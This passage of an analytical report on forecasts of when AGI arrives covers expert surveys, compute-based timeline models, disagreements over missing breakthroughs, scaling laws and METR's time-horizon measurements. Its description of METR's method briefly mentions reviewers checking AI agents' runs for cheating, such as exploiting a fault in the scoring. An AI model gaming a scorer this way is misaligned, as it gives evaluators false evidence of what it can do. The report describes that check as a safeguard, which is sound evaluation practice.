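The error affected one of 18 questions, and titotal does not think it undermines the rest of the report. In spring 2026 the panel received more direct questions about the dates of AGI and the rapid scenario, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes.

### Field, employer and financial interest

The groups described in the previous section had chosen to work on AGI or its dangers, and they gave early dates. The panel is a better test of whether forecasts differ by professional background, because its four groups of experts all answer the same questions. The institute compared each pair of groups on every question where one answer clearly implied faster progress than another. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about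 20 at the institute's 5% threshold.

This result counts against attributing the disagreement to economists' caution or the industry's enthusiasm. However, only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference between employees of these leading laboratories and everyone else. Forecasts do differ by background in some surveys. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did.

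The gap between company heads' forecasts and the panel's is much larger than the gap between the panel's own industry members and economists. In January 2025, according to *Introducing LEAP*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. Commercial interest and early access to new systems could each explain the larger gap, but we can't tell from these statements alone which matters more.

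Company spending on AI is less independent of AGI forecasts than it looks. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing most in AI often predict AGI soonest, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other. A firm may also invest because it fears a rival's success, even if it doubts that AGI is close. Financial interest can affect prediction markets too, since few people trade on events decades away, so a wealthy participant with a stake in AI could move the price.

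### Uncertainty within each person

Even if experts agreed perfectly, their forecasts would cover a wide range of dates, because each expert would be unsure of the date. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 49% of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from uncertainty within individual experts and 51% from disagreement between them.

In a simple example, two experts forecast the share of working hours in which people will use AI in 2030. One centres her forecast on 10% and the other on 30%, each with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two centres are each ten points from their average, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is therefore split evenly, and half of it would remain if both experts centred their forecasts on 20%.

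The estimate covers every question in the first three rounds on which panellists could express a range, including those on electricity use and drug sales. The panel had not yet given dates for AGI, so the split for those dates may be different.

Experts can disagree sharply even on a fairly precise question. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. The comparison of professions suggests that most such disagreement is within fields rather than between them.

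### Dates from the brain

Some forecasters calculate a date with a model. Their disagreements are easier to locate because they have to write down their assumptions. The most influential early model is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It uses the human brain to estimate how much compute a general intelligence needs.

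Cotra first estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain. She then estimated the compute needed to train such a system by comparing training with biological processes, such as a person's development to adulthood or the whole of evolution. She also projected how much compute a developer could afford each year, given falling chip prices, growing budgets and more efficient algorithms. The model's forecast is the date when a developer could first afford the required compute. Because she used a range of possible requirements, she got a range of dates, with a median of about 2050. Her target was transformative AI rather than human-level ability as such.

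The dates depend heavily on how much computation a forecaster thinks AGI requires and how fast the supply grows. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, growing up takes roughly 10²⁴ operations over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. If the brain does a thousand times more, the requirement rises to 10²⁷. Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, compute would increase by the extra factor of a thousand in a little over four years. If growth slowed to 25% a year, it would take 31 years.

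Estimates of the brain's compute vary by several orders of magnitude, and fairly small changes to the biological assumptions can move the forecast by decades. A deeper problem is that the model assumes enough compute, used with suitable algorithms, will produce general intelligence. Someone who thinks an essential idea is missing has no reason to accept the date, however accurate the estimate of the brain's compute.

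Compute and algorithms have improved faster than Cotra expected. According to Sarma and colleagues, models of this type give a central estimate of around 2030 when updated with recent data. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also writing for Open Philanthropy, extended the approach by adding a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of AI research and so speeds up its own development.

### Dates from the performance of current systems

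The group behind the *AI 2027* scenario released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model includes the same loop but relies on the record of existing AI systems instead of the brain. Its first milestone is an "automated coder". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

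The original version starts from METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. It relates this to "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. The user chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that would take. It then projects the growth of chips and research staff to estimate the year that level will be reached. In this projection, AI gradually takes over more of the coding, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. Once coding is fully automatic, a further stage models "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and projects progress up to superintelligence.

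The model has 33 adjustable inputs, and one can outweigh the rest. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the predicted date for an automated coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on whether, and by how much, each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that AI can complete tasks that take people three hours, with 80% success, and that an automated coder must manage tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The length of task that AI can complete at that success rate must then double between nine and ten times. If each doubling takes four months, this takes a little over three years. If the first takes four months and each one after that is 10% quicker than the last, it takes about two years, or nearly five if each is 10% slower. A few years of noisy data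 can't easily distinguish these cases. By comparison, raising the requirement from one year of work to three adds only about six months at a steady pace.

In the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months, Kokotajlo to four and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also cut the required time horizon from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

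In its next update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It prefers uplift, which has a clearer link to the milestone. A simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI currently doubles engineers' speed, that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, and that the gain (the uplift minus one) doubles every five months. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

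The table changes one number at a time, using other values that the AI Futures Project mentions.

| Assumption | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | 21 |
| Current uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, the bottom of METR's measured range | 44 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

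How much AI currently helps people with their work makes the largest difference to these probabilities, and people could measure it now. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thinks its own figures are too low because engineers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part in its study.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But they chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured values that supported their existing views. Their forecasts also assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so someone who accepted every number but expected governments to slow AI down would give a later date.

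METR's simpler alternative avoids time horizons and uses eight inputs. The share f of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)ᵛ)

Here C is compute, S is software efficiency, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. v controls how quickly further gains raise that share, f. Human researchers concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so they get 1/(1 − f) times as much done, which is twice as much when AI does half of the tasks and 100 times as much when it does 99%.

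METR's median date for 99% automation is 2032. The two inputs that delay it most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. METR estimates that moving from 50% to 73% automation could take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. It describes its input values as "basically educated guesses" and puts little weight on the exact year.

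None of these milestones is the same as HLMI, since an AI that can automate AI research may still be unable to do physical work such as fitting a kitchen. METR expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Such models can help people who expect current trends to continue refine their forecasts, but they offer little to someone who expects progress to stall.

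### Three cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast. In their study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes that separate forecasters. The first is whether current methods, with more compute and data, are enough for AGI. The second is how quickly AGI would spread through the economy. The third is how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level, which people in the field call "takeoff". The table shows how combinations of answers lead to different dates.

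| Position | Are current methods enough? | Spread through the economy | Further improvement | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | Yes, with small improvements | Probably fast | Fast, because AI speeds up AI research | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Some new ideas needed | No, but specific new designs would fill the gap | Uncertain | Gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| A new approach needed | No, deep learning has fundamental limits | Not central to the forecast | Too early to ask | 2050s or later |
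| Economic sceptic | Perhaps, and perhaps soon | Slow | Possibly fast inside laboratories | 2040s or later, for economic change |

Whether current methods are enough matters most for the date when a capability first exists. Suppose two people agree that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2036 if current methods are enough, and a 10% chance if they are not. The first thinks it 70% likely that they are enough, so her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The second thinks it only 20% likely, so his is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%. Their probabilities differ by a factor of more than two, even if they agree about every trend in chips and benchmarks. Later sections cover the evidence on whether current methods are enough.

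How fast AI spreads should not affect a forecast of its capability, but it matters a great deal for forecasts of employment or growth. This is why sceptics about AI's economic effects can accept an early date for the technology. People who expect a fast spread point to the rapid uptake of ChatGPT, and argue that a very capable AI could adapt itself to a workplace and solve its own deployment problems. Those who expect a slow one point to regulation, liability, the reorganisation of firms and the need to build robots and factories. A study of Danish workers found minimal economic effects up to early 2024, which could mean that AI has little effect or that its effects are delayed, as they were with electrification. Sarma and colleagues doubt that such data can settle the question before much more capable systems exist.

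Views about takeoff fall into three broad groups. Some researchers expect AI to speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each step. Others think that AI-driven research could produce years of progress in months inside a single laboratory, before outsiders notice. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or theoretical ideas to slow progress even after AI can do all the research.

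The takeoff question affects the date when AI reaches human level because the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would start before then, while AI was automating only part of the research. The share of AI research that AI performs would be the most direct evidence, but AI companies hold the best data on it. A rising share also might not mean faster progress, since companies might need more automation just to maintain the current pace.

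### Disagreement that survives discussion

Agreeing on definitions and sharing evidence would remove some of these differences. However, Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In a mild example, Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and a definition of the automated coder, but their medians were still two years apart after their update in early 2026.

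People may not realise how much they disagree. Forecasts of when HLMI would arrive varied enormously in the 2023 survey, yet 44% of those asked thought their view differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% thought it differed "a lot".

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether discussion would reduce disagreement. Superforecasters and specialists spent months exchanging arguments in a structured format, but at the end the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI. The tournament was mainly about risk, so the result is only indirect evidence about disagreement over dates. But estimates of risk depend partly on when people expect powerful AI, and the participants had more time and encouragement to change their minds than survey respondents get.

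One possible reason they did not is that neither group could point to past results that would give the other a strong reason to defer. Forecasters usually improve by seeing how their predictions turn out, and no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet been settled to everyone's satisfaction. Sarma and colleagues suggest that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. The specialists know the technology better, but they have no proven record of predicting AGI either.

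## How many breakthroughs do researchers think are missing, and which?

Researchers' estimates of how many conceptual breakthroughs AGI still needs range from none to half a dozen, and some researchers think the field needs a different approach altogether. Dario Amodei of Anthropic names no missing idea. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks one or two are probably needed. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks large language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. The gap researchers mention most often is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends.

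### Lists from before ChatGPT

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described four missing breakthroughs in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Machines would have to understand language well enough to gain common sense from it, and learn cumulatively by building new concepts and theories on old ones. They would also have to discover high-level actions for themselves, so that a plan could contain a step like "book a flight" instead of thousands of small movements. Finally, they would have to manage their own thinking, spending limited time on the thoughts most likely to help. Russell thought it was too hard to predict when such advances would come. For example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms in 1933, and Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction within a day of reading about his speech.

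Language has advanced the most since then. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing on the psychometric test described earlier, and it is a transformer, a design two years older than Russell's book. Much of what he expected to need a breakthrough therefore came from scaling up an existing idea. Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, are a start on managing thought, and AI agents now break large tasks into steps themselves. Cumulative learning has advanced the least and is still on today's lists as continual learning.

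The 23 leading figures in AI interviewed in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) agreed little on what AI still needed. Judea Pearl wanted machines that reason about cause and effect. Gary Marcus wanted more built-in structure and the use of symbols and rules. Yann LeCun wanted machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do.

Carla Zoe Cremer investigated the reasons for such disagreement in *Deep Limitations?* (2021). She interviewed 25 experts and compiled 40 limitations of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The experts disagreed about whether deep learning could overcome these limitations, particularly those in forming abstractions, applying knowledge to new situations, building explanations and planning. A long list of limitations therefore does not show that a new idea is needed, and this is also true of the lists researchers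 draw up today.

### No missing idea

Amodei expects AI to reach Nobel-laureate level across many fields by speeding up its own development. In a conversation with Hassabis that the World Economic Forum recorded at Davos in January 2026, he said AI's growing skill at coding and research would be the key driver of this feedback loop. He thought AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. The delays he mentioned were physical, such as chip manufacturing and training time. He could easily see the process taking a few years but found it very hard to see it taking longer.

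He does accept that models lack something. In an August 2025 interview quoted in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he suggested that developers might train a model to specialise in learning from the text it is given, or let it update itself as it reads. He considered these ideas "very close to the ideas we have now". His count of missing breakthroughs is therefore zero or one, depending on how new an idea must be to count as a breakthrough.

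The UK's AI Security Institute mostly interviewed experts who generally think that further scaling of language models will be enough for AGI. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* nevertheless identifies eight limitations, including unreliability, poor results on tasks that are hard to check, and a lack of original insight. These experts think much work remains, but they expect known methods to be sufficient.

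### One breakthrough, and engineering for the rest

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into three sizes: routine research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the transformer. They went through the abilities on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost marks in the psychometric test, which Khoja helped write, and judged what advances each would require. The table gives their main evidence, which dates from 2025.

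| Ability | Evidence in 2025 | Advance needed, according to Khoja and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of a spatial test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% | Routine engineering |
| Intuitive physics | The best models were barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible | Probably routine engineering |
| Reasoning on new problems | Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text | Routine engineering, mainly in perception |
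| Hearing and speech | A start-up's voice models outperformed those of the largest AI companies | Routine engineering, if companies make it a priority |
| Visual working memory | On a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, both below people | Routine engineering |
| Recalling facts without inventing them | GPT-5 gave invented answers to over 30% of questions on one test; Claude models did so far less often | Routine engineering |
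| Long-term memory storage | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | One standard breakthrough |

Some of these judgements have better support than others. The judgement on reasoning draws on a test in which an engineer enlarged a set of visual puzzles without changing their logic. People would hardly notice the difference, but the models did much worse, so at least part of their difficulty was in seeing the puzzles. On visual reasoning, GPT-5 had closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4o and people in 15 months. Intuitive physics had no comparable record of improvement. Khoja and Hiscott expected it to benefit from general progress, which is a reasonable guess but the least supported judgement in the table.

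Khoja and Hiscott put long-term memory storage in the middle category because companies were working hard on it and had plausible ideas to try. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the essay saying that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### One or two

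In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, a January 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Hassabis said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs". He suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the text that a model can take into account at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. He listed more than two items, so he presumably expects one idea to fix several of them. He left open whether scaling would be enough, but leaned towards needing something new. He was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI either way.

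Hassabis's target is much harder than the psychometric test that Khoja and Hiscott use. He wants a system with every human mental ability, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart, and would add the physical skill of an athlete. Although the two counts of missing breakthroughs are nearly the same, Hassabis expects one or two ideas to take AI considerably further.

His timeline shortened considerably during 2026. He told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away. In April he thought it very likely within five years and called compute the biggest bottleneck, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In June he said three to five years, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer".

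His list of gaps changed much less. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that in April he named continual learning, memory and uneven reasoning. It attributes part of his growing confidence to progress in AI agents. He had named long-term memory, planning and inconsistency as early as January 2025. None of the October coverage reports him announcing that a missing breakthrough had arrived. He may expect one soon, or he may now think that scaling will account for more of the progress, but his public remarks do not make clear which.

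### Several

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He listed several shortcomings of AI agents, among them that they could not learn continually, were poor at using computers and were not intelligent enough. He considered these problems solvable but difficult, and expected them to take the full decade to work through. His estimate suggests that AGI could be many years away even if few breakthroughs are missing, since a large amount of ordinary work can take as long as a discovery.

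*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It argues that language models have made no progress on any of them, and that nobody can predict how long basic research will take. The second claim is sound, but the first is overstated. For example, the lower rate of invented answers in Claude models is progress on reliability, even if the problem remains.

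Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, did not say how many breakthroughs are missing in his interview of November 2025. He argued that the years of scaling were giving way to a new period of research, because models generalise far worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He thought a student who did well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career, because that student's talent carries over to other work. Sutskever expected a system that can learn as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years. Better generalisation would count as one breakthrough, but a very large one, since generalisation affects almost everything else a model does.

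### A different approach

LeCun thinks predicting the next word is the wrong foundation. Text leaves out most of what a child learns by looking and touching, and he has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have through text. He also thinks predicting every detail of a video is wasteful, because many details, such as how leaves move in the wind, are unpredictable. He proposes a network that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and uses those predictions to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that would build such systems.

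Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. She told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that some models could solve Olympiad-level mathematics but still failed at simple sums. In her team's project, a language model might propose an answer, and a symbolic program, which follows fixed logical rules, would check whether the answer makes sense.

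This is already partly current practice. Language models run code to test their answers, and some pass their proofs to a program that checks every step. Hassabis is interested in hybrids too, and points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, combined neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves. LeCun's proposal is more radical, because it would replace the language model at the centre of the system.

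### What 76% of researchers doubted

The best-known evidence that AI researchers doubt scaling comes from a survey that AAAI ran for a March 2025 report on the future of the field. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Russell, who served on the report's panel, is quoted in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* as saying that the vast investment in scaling, without a comparable effort to understand the results, had always seemed to him "misplaced".

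The question did not ask how many ideas were missing or when anyone might find them. Researchers could have answered "very unlikely" whether they expected a single breakthrough the following year or AGI in 2150. Hassabis, who leans towards thinking something new is needed, could have sided with the majority and still held his present forecast of two to three years. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, since it might mean only making language models larger or might include the reasoning models and hybrids that laboratories were already developing.

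The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which deals with robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 76% comes from a smaller, self-selected group.

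The same caution applies to a second popular finding. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% of researchers think human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. The exact figure is 61.8%, but only about 160 people, a third of the full sample, took the reasoning questions.

The answers also date from early 2025 at the latest, when reasoning models were only a few months old. They are good evidence that many academics then doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI, but we can't infer much from them about what researchers think at the end of 2026.

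### What counts as one breakthrough

These counts are hard to compare because there is no agreed definition of a single breakthrough. Khoja and Hiscott would count the first reasoning models as one, but someone who regards them as a clever use of known training methods would not. The forum post treats data efficiency and generalisation as two problems, while Sutskever discusses them as closely connected. They could also be split further. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that "sample efficiency", the ability to learn from few examples, is probably a crude label for many abilities. Learning to drive in a few dozen hours, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a mathematical problem may have little in common.

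A single discovery could also close several gaps, as the transformer did for translation, summarising and question answering. The difference between Hassabis's "one or two" and a list of six may therefore be smaller than it looks, and comparing what people say about each gap is more informative than comparing totals.

### Continual learning and long-term memory

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, and ordinary use does not change them afterwards. A model can pick up a new rule from the text in its context window, but it loses the rule when the session ends unless another program saves it. A human employee, by contrast, gets better at a job over months without rereading every past conversation.

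Long-term memory is the part of continual learning that stores facts and events. Developers can imitate it by saving notes to a file and giving the relevant ones back to the model later. Continual learning also requires the model to become more skilled, and notes alone may not achieve this, just as reading about how to ride a bicycle is not enough to learn to ride one.

People who expect engineering to be enough want to extend these workarounds. Some of AISI's experts thought that longer context windows, better use of them, or quick adjustments to a model's weights for each job could provide the necessary adaptability. Others thought AGI would be impossible without true continual learning. Khoja and Hiscott agree with the second group, because relying on a long context window becomes impractical over weeks or months.

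Updating the weights with new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many things, so a change that improves one skill can damage another. A system that learned from every user would also need to decide what was true and worth keeping. Hassabis says the aim is to store only the important things, as the brain does. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from scratch by playing against itself, but a game ends with a clear result, and Hassabis does not know whether such methods will work in the "messy real world".

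Some researchers are developing models that write their own training examples from new material and then update their weights on them. AISI thinks these self-adapting models could be an early sign of continual learning if they move from demonstrations into real use. In January 2026, Google released Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its assistant draw on a user's own data. Hassabis called it "baby steps" because he wants a technique that changes the model itself, which he said nobody had "cracked" yet. As of October, 24matins still listed continual learning and memory among the main obstacles.

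### World models

A world model lets a system predict the results of its actions. A person carrying a full cup of coffee knows, without having to try it, that tilting the cup will cause a spill. Language models are trained on many descriptions of spills, but researchers disagree about how far this gives them a usable model of physical events.

Hassabis sees video generators as a step towards a world model. To produce 10 or 20 seconds of realistic video, DeepMind's Veo has to capture some of the ways liquids and objects move. He acknowledges that the results are not yet physically accurate, but he expects them to improve. DeepMind plans to merge its video, image and language systems into one model. A robot with a world model could simulate many possible actions and choose the best before moving.

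The near-chance results on intuitive physics in 2025 support LeCun's doubts, though the models tested have since been replaced. A model can also generate a convincing video without being able to identify which events are impossible. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI raises a different objection, that watching shows what tends to happen together, while acting lets a system test what causes what. For example, someone who has only watched videos of light switches could not be sure that the switch controls the lamp.

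Meeting that objection may not require robots. According to the same chapter, a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and only 20% of the respondents who answered its questions considered robotics essential to research on embodied AI. A sufficiently realistic simulation might provide the necessary practice, but it is unclear whether anyone can build one. The panel also found no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied systems with human-level ability.

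### Long-range planning

People make plans that take years to pay off. Hassabis gives the example of someone who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten. AI systems can plan over shorter periods, but he thinks long plans in the real world will require a world model, because the planner has to foresee the results of actions it cannot try out first.

Part of the problem is reliability, since small errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will finish a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, its chance rises to 90%, and an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes will succeed even more often. A modest engineering improvement can therefore look like a new ability to plan.

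Measured progress has been fast. AISI projected month-long software tasks by 2030 by extrapolating a time horizon that doubles every seven months. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a record time horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success. At that pace, the time horizon would reach one working month in the second half of 2027.

The case for a new idea rests on tasks without quick feedback. Developers can train a model to program by running its code and checking whether it works. But a business strategy may take years to show results, and it is then hard to tell which decision caused them. Training by trial and error works poorly when feedback is this slow and unclear. Success at longer software tasks does not show that AI has overcome this difficulty.

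### Posing original questions

At Davos, Hassabis described the "one or two missing ingredients" differently than he had to Kantrowitz. He said that AI could solve existing problems but could not come up with the question, theory or hypothesis itself, which he called the highest level of scientific creativity. AI systems had by then solved several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and they have solved harder ones since. These solutions do not meet Hassabis's standard, because someone else posed the problems.

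Most of AISI's experts also considered AI's lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. AI agents that write research papers had mostly reused existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. This matters for forecasts because the feedback loop that Amodei describes would be weaker if AI could run experiments but not think of good ones.

One engineering approach is to generate many ideas and keep the best. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this by combining language models with an evolutionary method that repeatedly varies the most successful candidates and tests the results. This works well when a computer can score each candidate, such as by measuring an algorithm's speed. The main reason to think something else is needed is that no such score exists for how interesting a question is, since the question's value may become clear only decades later.

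Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" for this ability. In Kanchwala's account, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version with a 1901 cut-off, in which the system would have to arrive at Einstein's 1905 discoveries, including special relativity.

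The results of either version would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a system might fail for lack of data rather than lack of creativity. Developers would also have to remove every later edition, footnote and commentary that revealed the answer. Success would be impressive, but failure would be weak evidence that a system falls short of most definitions of AGI, since nearly every working physicist would fail too. A system could fail the test and still meet the expert panel's definition, for example.

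## Could scaling and ordinary engineering be enough?

By late 2026, AI models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and one had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But models from the same autumn failed at ordinary research that depends on judgement. People who think scaling and engineering will lead to AGI expect this gap to close as earlier ones did, while sceptics think it shows that AGI requires an idea that is still missing.

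### The argument that known methods are enough

The argument begins with scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows:

L = k / Cᵃ

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, and k and a are constants that researchers find by training smaller models. Later versions add a minimum loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues measured a at about 0.05, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much compute. At the fivefold yearly growth described earlier, compute would grow a millionfold in a little under nine years.

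Better algorithms shorten the time needed to scale up. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, this is equivalent to having 30 times as much compute each year, so a millionfold gain takes about four years. A sixfold improvement can come from many small ones, since nineteen separate changes that each make training 10% more efficient multiply to a factor of about six.

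A falling loss does not show which abilities a model will gain, so the argument also relies on the historical record. Much of the language understanding that Stuart Russell expected to need a breakthrough came from scaling up the transformer. More recently, AI has become able to handle longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes this mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with improved reasoning and tool use. These improvements sound like the results of steady engineering. If they have been enough to take AI from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a day, perhaps they will be enough for tasks of a month or a year.

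### The argument that they are not

Sceptics reply that test scores can rise without a matching rise in general competence. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that researchers have found questions from widely used benchmarks in training data. Developers also train models for the kinds of problem that the benchmarks contain.

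The limited supply of human writing is another difficulty. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, if trends continued, developers would be training models on the entire stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning is a partial solution. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Models can keep practising this way indefinitely, but only on problems whose answers can be scored reliably.

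Recent progress fits that limitation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the result. WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. But Epoch had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

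Some abilities may not improve with scale at all. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the psychometric test described earlier, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage. Someone who thinks engineering is enough can fairly reply that companies choose to fix a model's weights after training, so these scores are weak evidence about what would happen if companies let the weights keep changing. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that a larger model of the same design would not have solved the problem.

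### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence for steady progress is the time horizon, for which METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring.

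METR next fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the time t that a task takes a person. In a simple form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

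An agent is typically several times faster than a person at the tasks it completes. It also tends to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

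### From one hour to 27

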